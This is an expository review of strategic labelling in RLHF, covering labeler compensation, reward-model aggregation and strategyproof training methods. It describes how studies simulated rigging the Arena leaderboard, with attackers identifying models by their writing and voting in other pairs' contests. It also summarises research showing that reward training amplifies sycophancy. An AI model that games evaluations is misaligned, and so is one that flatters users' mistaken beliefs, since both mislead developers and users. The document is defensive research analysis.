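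A labeler choosing between two responses also can't exaggerate, since she can do no more for a response than choose it. To compensate, she would have to vote against her own opinion in other comparisons. For example, if she thought her colleagues were too fond of long answers, she could choose the shorter answer even when she thought the longer one was better. This might be worthwhile if she were one of five people who each labelled a fifth of the data, but it would be pointless if she were one of thousands.

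A contractor's strongest motive may be to keep the job. When researchers screen labelers for agreement, she does best to give the label she thinks the researchers would give, like a crowd worker paid a bonus for agreement. This pulls labels toward the researchers' opinion, whatever the other contractors do. Some contractors may also want the model to share their values, as Kleine Buening and colleagues suppose, but no one knows how many do. Coyne calls for interviews with labelers about what the work is like for them.

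### Users and invited members of the public

Someone who clicks thumbs down in an ordinary chat window sees no tally of other people's clicks, and usually there is nothing to tally, because the model wrote that answer for her alone. She may care a good deal about how the model behaves, or she may only be venting, like the reviewers who want to express themselves. She can't click harder to make up for users who like what she dislikes, but she can choose when to click. Like the Amazon reviewers who posted only when they disagreed, she could click honestly every time and still give a lopsided picture of what she thinks.

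Members of the public have more say in schemes such as Collective Constitutional AI, which Coyne also describes. A group chosen to represent the public picks the principles, and an AI model applies them when it judges responses. The participants know that their choices will shape the model, so they are more likely than contractors to have a target in mind. Whether they could compensate depends partly on whether the organisers show them running totals and tell them how the votes will be counted.

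### Leaderboard voters

Voters on public leaderboards come closest to meeting all four conditions. On Arena, a website that used to be called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the votes go into a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score. If two models have scores a and b, the chance that the first beats the second is

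e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Anyone can look up the ranking, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says the ranking code is public. Voters also have reason to think the result matters. Arena's *How It Works* says developers receive some of the voters' feedback, and LMArena once told visitors that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained". A single vote among millions has little effect, but people may vote as often as they like, and a new model can enter the ranking with as few as 1,000 votes.

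The main obstacle to compensation on Arena is that the site hides the models' names until a visitor has voted. A visitor who thinks a model ranks too high can't mark it down if she doesn't know which answers it wrote. Arena also ignores any vote she casts after seeing the names.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested how much someone could change the rankings by seeing through this anonymity. It found that models can be identified by their writing. It then added false votes to a simulated copy of the leaderboard, assuming an attacker who recognised a chosen model 95% of the time and voted only when it seemed to appear. Among the top five models, six of the eight possible one-place moves took fewer than 1,000 votes. Moving the third-placed model down one place took 3,125 votes, and moving the fifth to first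 took 3,127. To cast those 3,127 votes, the attacker would have had to submit about 206,000 prompts, because the site seldom picked the chosen model.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to avoid that waste by voting in every contest, including those between two other models. An example with three models that have each met 100 times shows why this works.

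| | A beats B | A beats C | B beats C | Total wins for A | Total wins for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | 49 | 60 | 60 | 109 | 111 |
| Three B–C votes switched to C | 49 | 60 | 57 | 109 | 108 |

When every pair of models has been compared equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks models by total wins. Model A therefore overtakes B, although no vote involving A has changed. In simulations with about 1.7 million past votes, Min and colleagues found that a few hundred votes of this kind could raise a model's rank.

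*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Raising a model two or three places typically took under 2,000 votes, and some models rose 15 to 20 places with up to 10,000. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Arena's text leaderboard now has over 5 million votes, so if that proportion holds, raising a model two or three places there could take as many as 100,000.

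They also found a way to raise a model's rank without false votes. One model rose from 33rd to 18th when they added contests with Hungarian prompts, in which it did unusually well. A supporter could get the same effect by writing every prompt in Hungarian and voting honestly.

These studies measure how much someone who knows the rule could influence the rankings. They don't show that voters do this, since every attack was simulated, and the people running Chatbot Arena knew of no real attempts as of January 2025. Like the judge who favours a compatriot, the imagined attacker wants his model to rise regardless of its quality, so he isn't compensating either.

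Huang and colleagues had warned the site in August 2024. It already blocked bots, limited how fast people could vote and looked for malicious users, and it was adding logins and tests to tell people from machines. Without these defences, the attack would have cost about $440, nearly all of it for learning to recognise the model. The researchers also tried flagging users whose votes differ from everyone else's. An attacker can get round this by voting in line with the public ranking whenever his own model isn't involved. The site could catch him by publishing a slightly scrambled ranking, but honest readers would then get a less accurate one. The test might also flag honest voters with unusual tastes.

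### Labelers who disagree with themselves

To compensate, a labeler must have an honest score in mind and give a different one, but many labelers may not have a settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets in which people rated similar material more than once. One person gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 out of 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version 0. When two prompts in the harm dataset, PluriHarms, asked for much the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points about one time in six.

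The researchers then measured inconsistency across all of PluriHarms. They sorted prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random selections of their ratings. They report that removing the inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by over 13 points out of 100.

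Both figures probably overstate the effect of the filter. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.19 points higher than the other half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. As for the verdicts, PluriHarms has 150 prompts, and 18.6% of 150 is about 28. The paper's appendix reports 17 changed verdicts when only the consistent half remained and 11 when only the inconsistent half did, which add up to 28. If that is where the figure comes from, removing the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of the verdicts. (These were majorities of five raters drawn at random. Larger groups would presumably be steadier.)

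The measure is also debatable, because prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. A rater who gives 20 to a mild privacy request, 60 to a worrying one and 95 to a dangerous one looks less consistent than a rater who gives all three 95, though the first rater may have read them more carefully.

Even so, if a person's rating of the same request can move by 30 points for no obvious reason, a deliberate shift of 10 points would be hard to detect. Filtering out inconsistent raters wouldn't necessarily help. In the model that Kleine Buening and colleagues use, a strategic labeler answers every question as if she held a different set of preferences, so her false answers are consistent with one another. Someone who rated everything remotely risky at 100 to raise the average would easily pass the PluriHarms test, and the filter would then give her more influence. Nothing suggests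 that the stricter raters in PluriHarms were doing this.

Inconsistent rating can also look strategic. Suppose a bored labeler picks numbers at random, so that her ratings average 50. When her colleagues average 90, she is typically 40 points below them, and when they average 10, 40 points above. Anyone who looked only at these gaps would think she was trying to offset the group's scores. But her own scores average about 50 whatever her colleagues give, which shows that she isn't responding to them.

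Conversely, a consistency check can misclassify a labeler who compensates as having no real opinion. She may give the same response a 20 one week and a 70 the next because she expects different colleagues to be rating it.

Ghafouri and colleagues note that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, so boredom is unlikely to be the only cause. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers another possible cause, that working conditions change a labeler's state and therefore her labels.

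Asking people to rate some items twice would help separate these causes. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. A developer could also adapt the test suggested for review sites. Before the second rating, it would tell some labelers, chosen at random, about colleagues who had rated the response highly and tell others about colleagues who had rated it poorly. Random inconsistency would be the same in both groups, but herding or compensation would make their ratings differ. However, the test would show how labelers behave when they know their colleagues' scores, which most contractors don't.

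### When a shifted label is a vote

Whether a developer should mind a shifted label depends on the labeler's role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Labelers in the *extension* role apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Those in the *evidence* role help the designers learn a fact or what a community thinks. Those in the *authority* role decide as representatives of the public, and the designers have reason to comply even if they disagree.

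Suppose a labeler has to rate how offensive a joke is, from 0 to 10. She would give it a 2 herself, but she thinks the company would give it a 7 and most people would give it a 5. She should answer 7 if her role is to extend the designers' judgement and 5 if it is to provide evidence about the community, but she may answer 2 if she is a representative with authority. None of these answers is a lie, although only the 2 is her honest score as defined for panels.

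Compensation is a fault in the first two roles. A labeler who stands in for the designers should not pursue a target of her own. If she thinks her colleagues have misread the guidelines, she can say so in the chat room. A labeler who provides evidence distorts it by exaggerating. If 30% of people find a joke offensive, the designers need to know that figure, and labelers who shift their labels to change the combined result will hide it.

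The case is different when labelers serve as an authority, a role Coyne compares to a "mini-legislature". People who vote tactically in an election aren't usually accused of fraud, and if a shifted label is a vote, it makes little sense to blame the labeler. Coyne's paper isn't about strategic rating, so this argument goes beyond it. It is still unfair if labelers who understand the rule for combining labels get more of what they want than those who don't, but that is a reason to change the rule.

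Arena's voters have a weak claim to this kind of authority. Coyne argues that it depends on labelers being a random or representative sample of the public, but Arena's voters choose to take part and can vote as often as they like. Their votes are better understood as evidence of which answers people like, and votes cast to influence the ranking make that evidence worse.

In practice, labelers often can't tell which role they have. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT asked them to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't make clear whose idea of harmless to use. Coyne suspects that vague instructions like this explain some of the disagreement between labelers. One person gives the joke a 7 and another gives it a 2 because they answered different questions, but someone who sees only the scores could mistake the difference for carelessness or tactical voting.

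Coyne argues that it makes little sense to recruit people as stakeholders and then remove those who disagree with the designers or with one another. A filter meant to catch labelers who exaggerate strategically could also remove a sincere minority by accident, since both groups' scores may be far from the average.

Coyne recommends different procedures for different kinds of questions. Designers can use their own taste to decide whether a model sounds excited or neutral, and people with relevant knowledge should judge whether it gives the right dose of a medicine. Coyne would let representatives of the public decide whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy. People care most about questions of that kind, and labelers who are told they are representatives also learn that their answers count. They are therefore most likely to compensate on the questions where they have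 the best claim to be voting. For those questions, a developer would do better to choose a rule for combining scores that doesn't reward compensation than to screen out the people who try it.

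## How shifted labels distort a reward model

How a developer fits a reward model determines how the labels are combined, and so what a labeler can gain by shifting hers. Fitting numerical ratings usually amounts to averaging them, so a labeler can sway the result by exaggerating her ratings, as a sports judge can. Fitting choices between pairs of responses roughly amounts to a Borda count. A labeler can't exaggerate a choice, but she can sometimes help her favourite response by voting against one she likes nearly as much.

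### Ratings

A developer can fit a reward model to ratings by least squares, which means choosing the predictions that minimize the sum of the squared errors. If five labelers give a response 6, 6, 7, 7 and 9, the best single prediction is their mean, 7. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that least squares always gives the mean if the model can give each response its own score. If one of the five labelers lowers their rating by 5 points, the reward therefore falls by 1.

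Suppose five labelers rate four responses, see one another's scores and keep revising until nobody can gain, like the raters in the laboratory votes.

| Response | Honest scores | Mean | Strategic scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5, 7 | 6 | 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 6, 6.5, 7, 7.5, 8 | 7 | 0, 2.5, 10, 10, 10 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 7, 7.5, 8, 8.5, 9 | 8 | 0, 7.5, 10, 10, 10 | 7.5 |
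| 4 | 8, 8.5, 9, 9.5, 10 | 9 | 0, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 8 |

The mean honest scores are one point apart, but the mean strategic scores are 0.5, 1 and 0.5 points apart. A reward model trained on the strategic scores would learn to rank the responses correctly but would learn the wrong distances between their scores. It would also train on some very misleading labels, such as the 0 for response 4 from a labeler who thinks it deserves an 8.

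Strategic scores can also change the order in which responses rank. If four labelers think a response deserves 7 and the fifth thinks it deserves 0, their honest scores average 5.6, which puts it below a response that all five think deserves 6. But if the four offset the 0 by reporting 8.75 each, the mean rises to 7 and the divisive response gets the higher reward.

A reward model has to score responses that nobody has labelled, so it pools what it learns from similar ones. This pooling can give a labeler a reason to shift her score even when each response gets only one label. If the model scored each response purely by its own label, she would have no such reason, since her score alone would decide the result. Suppose five labelers each rate a different long-winded answer, and the model treats the five answers as nearly the same. One labeler thinks such answers deserve 7 and expects the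 other four scores to average 8. If she is right, reporting 3 brings the mean of all five to 7.

This shift would be hard to detect, because the answer's only label in the data would be her 3, with no others to compare it with. It could also have effects she didn't intend. If that answer were the only one with a table, the model might learn to give lower scores to answers with tables.

### Correcting for each labeler

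Some shifts do little harm. If a labeler rates a random selection of responses and scores them all two points too low, all the rewards fall by about the same amount and stay in the same order. A developer can also estimate a habit like this and correct for it.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, does this by fitting a line for each labeler:

score = slope × reward + offset

The offset captures how generous a labeler is, and the slope captures how widely she spreads her scores. Labelers with few ratings get a line closer to the average labeler's. On PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of AI responses from 0 to 100, the correction reduced the typical error in predicting a person's other ratings by 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Most of this gain came from the offsets.

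But Raj applies the correction after training the reward model, and proves that it never changes a labeler's predicted ranking of responses as long as her slope is positive. The correction predicts people's scores better, but it can't repair a ranking that shifted labels have already distorted. A developer could instead estimate the labelers' habits and the responses' scores together, as *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) does for clinicians' ratings of answers to mental-health questions. That paper also limits how large each clinician's offset and slope can be, to keep most of the real differences of opinion.

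Either kind of correction can remove compensation only if the labeler shifts all her scores in the same way. If she thinks her colleagues overrate everything by a point, she lowers all her scores equally, at least until she reaches the bottom of the scale, and an offset removes the shift. Suppose instead that she objects only to long answers, which make up half of what she rates, and marks them down by 4 points. Her average shift is −2, so the correction adds 2 points to every score. The long answers' scores are then 2 points too low and the short answers' scores 2 points too high, so long answers are still marked down by 4 points relative to short ones.

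Another approach is to estimate how reliable each labeler is and adjust the training accordingly. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) found that most labelers in one large dataset scored between 0.5 and 0.8 on its reliability measure. Most of the very low scores belonged to people who had labelled too little for a stable estimate. Like other filters, such a measure could penalise sincere labelers with unusual views.

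### Comparisons

Developers more often ask labelers to choose the better of two responses, and fit the Bradley–Terry model that Arena uses for its leaderboard, with each response's reward r in place of an AI model's score. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. If it is 0, a labeler is equally likely to choose either response. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. To fit the model, the developer looks for the rewards that minimise the sum, over all comparisons, of

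log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

This penalty is close to zero when the model gives the chosen response a much higher reward than the rejected one, and large when it does the reverse.

A labeler who can only choose between A and B can't exaggerate her preference, but she can still misreport it by flipping her choice. With 100 labels on a single pair, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is the logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to B's. Flipping one label from A to B changes the gap by 0.04 if the labels were split 50 to 50, and by 0.70 if they were split 99 to 1 in A's favor. So a flip is most likely to change the order of the rewards when opinion is evenly divided, but it changes the size of the gap most when people nearly all agree.

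A labeler can gain from choosing the response she likes less only when there are three or more responses, because with two, that choice just hurts the one she prefers.

### A Borda count in disguise

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when labelers disagree, a single Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to all their choices ranks the responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count here is the sum of the shares of labelers who prefer it to each of the other responses.

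The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each response's predicted wins match its actual wins. If the model predicted too few wins for a response, raising that response's reward would improve the fit. Predicted wins rise with reward, so a response that wins more often must have a higher reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this property to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo.

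Suppose 60% of labelers rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the scores if everyone is honest, and if the 60% pretend to rank them A, C, B.

| Response | Everyone honest | The 60% report A, C, B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| C | 0.4 + 0.0 = 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 |

If everyone is honest, B wins even though 60% of labelers prefer A to B, because all of them prefer B to C. The 60% can make A win by choosing C over B, and not all of them have to do it. If 25 of every 100 labelers flip that comparison, A's win rates against the other two add up to 1.2, B's add up to 1.15, and C stays last. The other 40% can't counter this by changing their answers, since they already put B first and A last.

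If all of the 60% flip, C also overtakes B, even though every labeler prefers B to C. The reward model would then contradict a unanimous opinion, and nobody could tell from the labels that it was unanimous.

The flip compensates for the support that the 60% expect B to get from others, so it can backfire if they guess wrong. Suppose the other 40% rank the responses C, B, A. With honest labels, A would win with 1.2, against 1.0 for B and 0.8 for C. If the 60% flip anyway, C, their last choice, beats B every time and wins with 1.4.

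Siththaranjan and colleagues take the incentive to misreport from earlier work on Borda voting and don't test whether labelers act on it. One labeler among thousands could hardly change the totals in this example. The danger is greater with few labelers. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic labeler can make the result of one existing training method almost arbitrarily bad.

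The Borda result also assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs, and a model that can give every response any reward. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. If developers compare some responses more often than others, the frequent opponents count for more in the score, so flipping a rare comparison changes the score less. A real reward model scores all responses with the same parameters, so changing one reward changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this kind can rank one response above another that everyone prefers, even when all the labels are honest.

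Many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting the model to these choices ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote, a method known as Copeland's rule. In the example, A beats both B and C, so the 60% get what they want by being honest. Other sets of preferences could still give someone a reason to misreport, since the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also applies to this rule.

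### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons prevent exaggeration because they record only which response a rater prefers, not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The low-income minority badly needs that information. A model that learned the average benefit to students would mention the grants, but one that learns from comparisons leaves them out.

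Ratings would let the minority say how much the grants matter to them, but they would also let anyone else pretend to care that much. Developers can't avoid the choice between ratings and comparisons by analysing comparisons better. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of a response from comparisons alone. In their example, response A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half the labelers and −1 to the rest. B is better on average, but the labels split 50 to 50. They would split the same way if B were worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, which would make B worse on average.

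*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that a developer can estimate the average preference by recording how long each choice takes as well as the choice itself, if people decide the way a standard psychological model describes. A labeler who knew that response times were being used could presumably fake a strong preference by answering quickly.

### How training enlarges a small error

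Developers usually train the AI model to earn high rewards while penalising it for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. In theory, the best balance gives each response a new share of the model's output, in proportion to

starting share × e^(β × reward)

where β (beta) is larger the harder the training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose two responses start out equally common and one has a reward 0.1 higher. Its share rises to 52% if β is 1, to 73% if β is 10 and to 99% if β is 50.

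Applied to the example with 60% and 40% of labelers, and assuming that A, B and C start out equally common, the formula gives these shares:

| Response | Honest, β = 2 | Flipped, β = 2 | Honest, β = 10 | Flipped, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | 52% | 5% | 93% |
| B | 63% | 18% | 95% | under 1% |
| C | 3% | 30% | under 1% | 6% |

The same flipped labels lowered B by 45 percentage points with the weaker training and reduced it to almost zero with the stronger training.

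In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this formula to prove when training makes a behaviour more common. Weak training does this if responses that show the behaviour have higher rewards on average than those that don't. With strong training, a few responses with extremely high rewards can outweigh the average. The effect is small for behaviours the model almost always or almost never showed before training.

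The researchers tested the idea on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they collected 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the model wrote more responses, the winner was sycophantic more often on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less often on the others.

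The labelers behind those reward models may have sincerely liked agreeable answers, but a strategic shift of the same size would have the same effect. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but have not tested, that models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also label the responses, since they may believe the mistakes in their own prompts.

Under the same formula, adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the shares unchanged, so a shift of this kind has no effect. Random mistakes do limited damage. If labelers flip 10% of their choices at random in the honest example, the scores become 1.16 for A, 1.32 for B and 0.52 for C. The gaps shrink, but the order stays the same. Strategic flips are more harmful because they all fall on the same comparison.

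Mistakes that many labelers share don't average out, even when they're unintentional. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesizes that when working conditions affect many labelers in the same way, the reward model could learn the resulting shift in their labels, and training could then amplify it.

### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy called distributional preference learning. For each response, the model predicts how likely each possible score is, rather than giving a single reward. It can then distinguish a response that everyone finds fairly good from one that people either love or hate, even if their average scores are the same.

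In one version, each response has a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The chance that A beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. The other version gives probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores, so it can also represent opinions that cluster at both ends.

The researchers first tried this on simulated data, where it correctly gave a wide spread to the options that people disagreed about. They then used real conversations in which some labels favoured the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. To keep the model from guessing the instruction from the prompt, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data under the opposite instruction. In the bell-curve version, the responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness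 labels and 0.53 for the two combined. A developer can therefore treat a low figure as a warning that the labels mix different standards.

They also tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick an AI model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. Ranking responses by their average predicted score raised this rate to 30.5% for the bell-curve model and 32.1% for the ten-score model. Ranking them by a pessimistic score, which a response had only a 1% chance of falling below, lowered the rates to 20.3% and 13.4%. This made the bell-curve model two percentage points less accurate at judging which response was more helpful, but did not reduce the ten-score model's accuracy.

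This caution might encourage strategic rating. If 5% of labelers always vote against a type of response, its average score hardly changes, but its pessimistic score could fall sharply. A small group could then block responses that it merely disliked. This is a guess, because the experiment had no strategic labelers.

Later studies found that such models can detect disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that ordinary reward models gave similar rewards whether people agreed or disagreed about a pair of responses. Models that predicted a distribution were better at identifying divisive responses, especially when trained with a different method from the original bell-curve one. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that human scores often form separate clusters, and that its model predicted several peaks more often where people disagreed more. Strategic scores at both ends of the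 scale would also form clusters, so we can't tell from the peaks whether the disagreement is sincere.

The bell-curve version also can't determine the size of the spread from comparisons alone, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the predicted choices exactly the same. It doesn't change which responses look most divisive, but it does make the spreads from two models hard to compare. Fang and colleagues prove that two extra labels per response solve the problem, one for whether it passes a low standard of quality and one for whether it passes a high one. In their experiments on four datasets, adding these labels also improved the reward models and the AI models trained on them. The labels came from other reward models or AI judges, which wouldn't share the labelers' motives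 but could have biases of their own.

Even a correct measure of disagreement doesn't show why labelers disagree. If labels for a pair split 50 to 50, half the labelers may firmly prefer each response, everyone may be guessing, or everyone may think it's a tie. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that these cases can't be told apart from anonymous choices without further assumptions. Asking the same people twice separates firm opinions from guesses, because people with firm opinions repeat their answers. Letting them answer "neither" reveals the ties. They have tested this only on simulated data. A labeler who gives the opposite of their real preference every time they see a comparison would still appear to have a firm opinion.

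## Training methods built for strategic labelers

Researchers have designed training methods that give labelers little or no reason to shift their answers. One uses the median of the labelers' preferences instead of the mean, another gives more weight to labelers who are good at predicting what customers like, and a third charges labelers for their effect on others. Each method guards against a different motive for shifting answers. Tests so far have used simulations or answers from people with no known reason to misreport, so nobody knows how strategic labelers would respond.

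### An example with two labelers

Kleine Buening and colleagues study labelers who want the finished model to suit their own preferences. Each response has known features, such as how detailed or how funny it is, and a labeler's reward for it is a weighted sum of those features. In the simplest methods, the developer estimates each labeler's weights from that labeler's comparisons and then looks for the model with the highest average reward.

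Suppose the model can give one of two responses: a, with features (1/2, 1/2), or b, with features (3/4, 0). The first labeler values only the first feature, so her weights are (1, 0). The second values only the second feature, so his are (0, 1).

| | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler, honest (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second labeler, honest (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
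| First labeler, reporting (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total if she reports (1, −1) | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both labelers report honestly, the developer selects a. If the first labeler reports (1, −1), pretending to dislike the second feature, the developer selects b. The first labeler's value then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the second's falls from 1/2 to 0, and their true total falls from 1 to 3/4.

This is compensatory rating. Her −1 cancels his 1, so the reported weights add up to (1, 0), her own weights. She doesn't state the weights she reports directly, but answers every comparison as someone who held them would. For example, if two responses are equal on the first feature, she tends to choose the one with less of the second.

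The labeler can also exaggerate the strength of a preference, but only over multiple comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that stronger preferences lead to more consistent choices, so she can make a mild preference look strong by choosing more consistently.

Some methods are meant to be fairer because they select whatever is best for the least satisfied labeler, but a labeler can still gain from the same lie. Suppose the second labeler's weights are (1/2, 1/2). Response a is then worth 1/2 to both labelers, while b is worth 3/4 to the first and 3/8 to the second, so the developer selects a. If the first labeler again reports (1, −1), a seems worthless to her and the developer selects b.

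The harm to others can be far larger than the liar's gain. Suppose four labelers each give the first feature a weight of 1/4, a fifth gives the second feature a weight of 1, and nobody cares about a third feature. Response a has features (0.99, 0, 0) and b has (0, 0.01, 1). Honest reports give totals of 0.99 for a and 0.01 for b. If the fifth labeler falsely reports a weight of 1 on the third feature and 0 on the others, b's reported total becomes 1 and the developer selects it. She gains 0.01, while the other four lose a combined 0.99.

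### The price of honesty

A training method is strategyproof in this setting if no labeler can expect a better model by answering with false weights, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case.

The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes a response with its own feature, so labelers can rank the responses in any order. Each labeler values her favourite at 1, her second choice at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under such a rule either the same voter always decides the winner or at most two candidates can ever win.

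Both kinds of rule can do badly. Suppose the first of five labelers likes A best and B a close second, while the other four like B best and A least. B is worth almost 5 in total and A about 1, so a rule that follows only the first labeler gets about a fifth of the possible total. A rule that can choose between only two responses does even worse if everyone's top two choices are other responses.

Choosing a labeler at random doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each of the five labelers has a different favourite, but B is everyone's second choice. Following a random labeler's choice gives a total of about 1, whereas B would give almost 5. The proof extends to all random methods, because Gibbard also showed that a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of the two kinds of rule.

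This limits what a method can guarantee, but it doesn't predict how the method will usually perform. It applies only to methods that must work for every possible set of responses and preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming more about what the model can do.

### The pessimistic median

In the Pessimistic Median of MLEs method, an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's answers most probable. The method has five steps.

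1. Estimate each labeler's weights from her own comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that very probably contains the weights she answered with. More comparisons make the region smaller.
3. Pick one set of weights from each labeler's region and take the median for each feature separately. Do this for every possible combination of picks, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each model the developer could train by its reward under whichever of these medians is worst for it. This is the pessimistic part.
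5. Choose the model with the highest score.

Suppose the developer knows three labelers' weights exactly, and the model can set detail and humour anywhere from −1 to 1.

| | Detail | Humour |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler | 3 | 1 |
| Second labeler | 1 | −2 |
| Third labeler | −1 | 2 |
| Mean | 1 | 1/3 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |

Under either rule, the model sets both features to 1. The second labeler dislikes humour. If she reports −4 instead of −2, the mean for humour falls to −1/3, and a model trained on the mean sets humour to −1. The median stays at 1, so a model trained on the median still sets it to 1.

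Only the sign of each median matters in this example, because the model moves each feature as far as it can in that direction. With an odd number of labelers, the method therefore amounts to a majority vote on each feature, and a labeler gains nothing by exaggerating her preference or voting against it.

In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights, and errors can make a slight liking look like a dislike. A labeler might then gain by answering more consistently than she really feels, to make sure the developer gets her side right. The method is therefore only approximately strategyproof. With high probability, labeler i can gain at most

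c × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each labeler answers, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails and c is a constant. The number κᵢ (kappa) is larger when her comparisons tell the developer less about the responses that possible models might give. It has to cover every possible model, because a lie could push training toward any of them. To halve the limit on her gain, the developer needs about four times as many comparisons from her.

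The second guarantee limits how far the average reward falls short of the best possible:

c × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + c × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here κ* depends only on how well the comparisons cover the best model. The first term accounts for the gap between the median and the mean, and shrinks as the developer adds labelers. The second accounts for errors in the estimates. If the number of labelers doubles, keeping the second term from growing requires roughly four times as many comparisons from each labeler and eight times as many across all labelers.

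Both guarantees require rewards to be weighted sums of known features, and the model to be able to adjust each feature independently. Real responses may not allow this, since a more detailed answer is usually longer as well. When features are linked, the median can reward exaggeration again. Suppose the model has to choose between the original responses a and b, and three labelers have these weights:

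| | Weights | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeler | (1, 0.4) | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Second labeler | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.55 | 0.375 |
| Third labeler | (3, 2) | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Median | (1, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.75 |

Under the median, a scores higher than b. If the first labeler reports (3, 0.4), the median becomes (3, 0.6), under which a scores 1.8 and b scores 2.25. The developer then selects b, which only that labeler prefers.

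A developer could search for such cases by computer. An and Du describe a similar test for auction rules, in which a program looks for the false bid that would benefit a bidder most. They warn that a weak search can miss profitable false bids and make a rule look safer than it is.

The 2025 preprint on the pessimistic median contains proofs but no experiments. Kleine Buening and colleagues later published the work at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. The abstract of that version contains the same main claims and no mention of experiments.

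### Weighting labelers by accuracy

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider a developer who collects labels in rounds, perhaps weekly. For each pair of responses, a labeler gives the probability that the first is better. The developer trains on a weighted average of these probabilities, releases the model and finds out which responses customers actually preferred. Each labeler's weight then changes to

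new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The error is the gap between her probability and the outcome, which is 1 if customers preferred the first response and 0 if they didn't. The step size α controls how quickly weights change.

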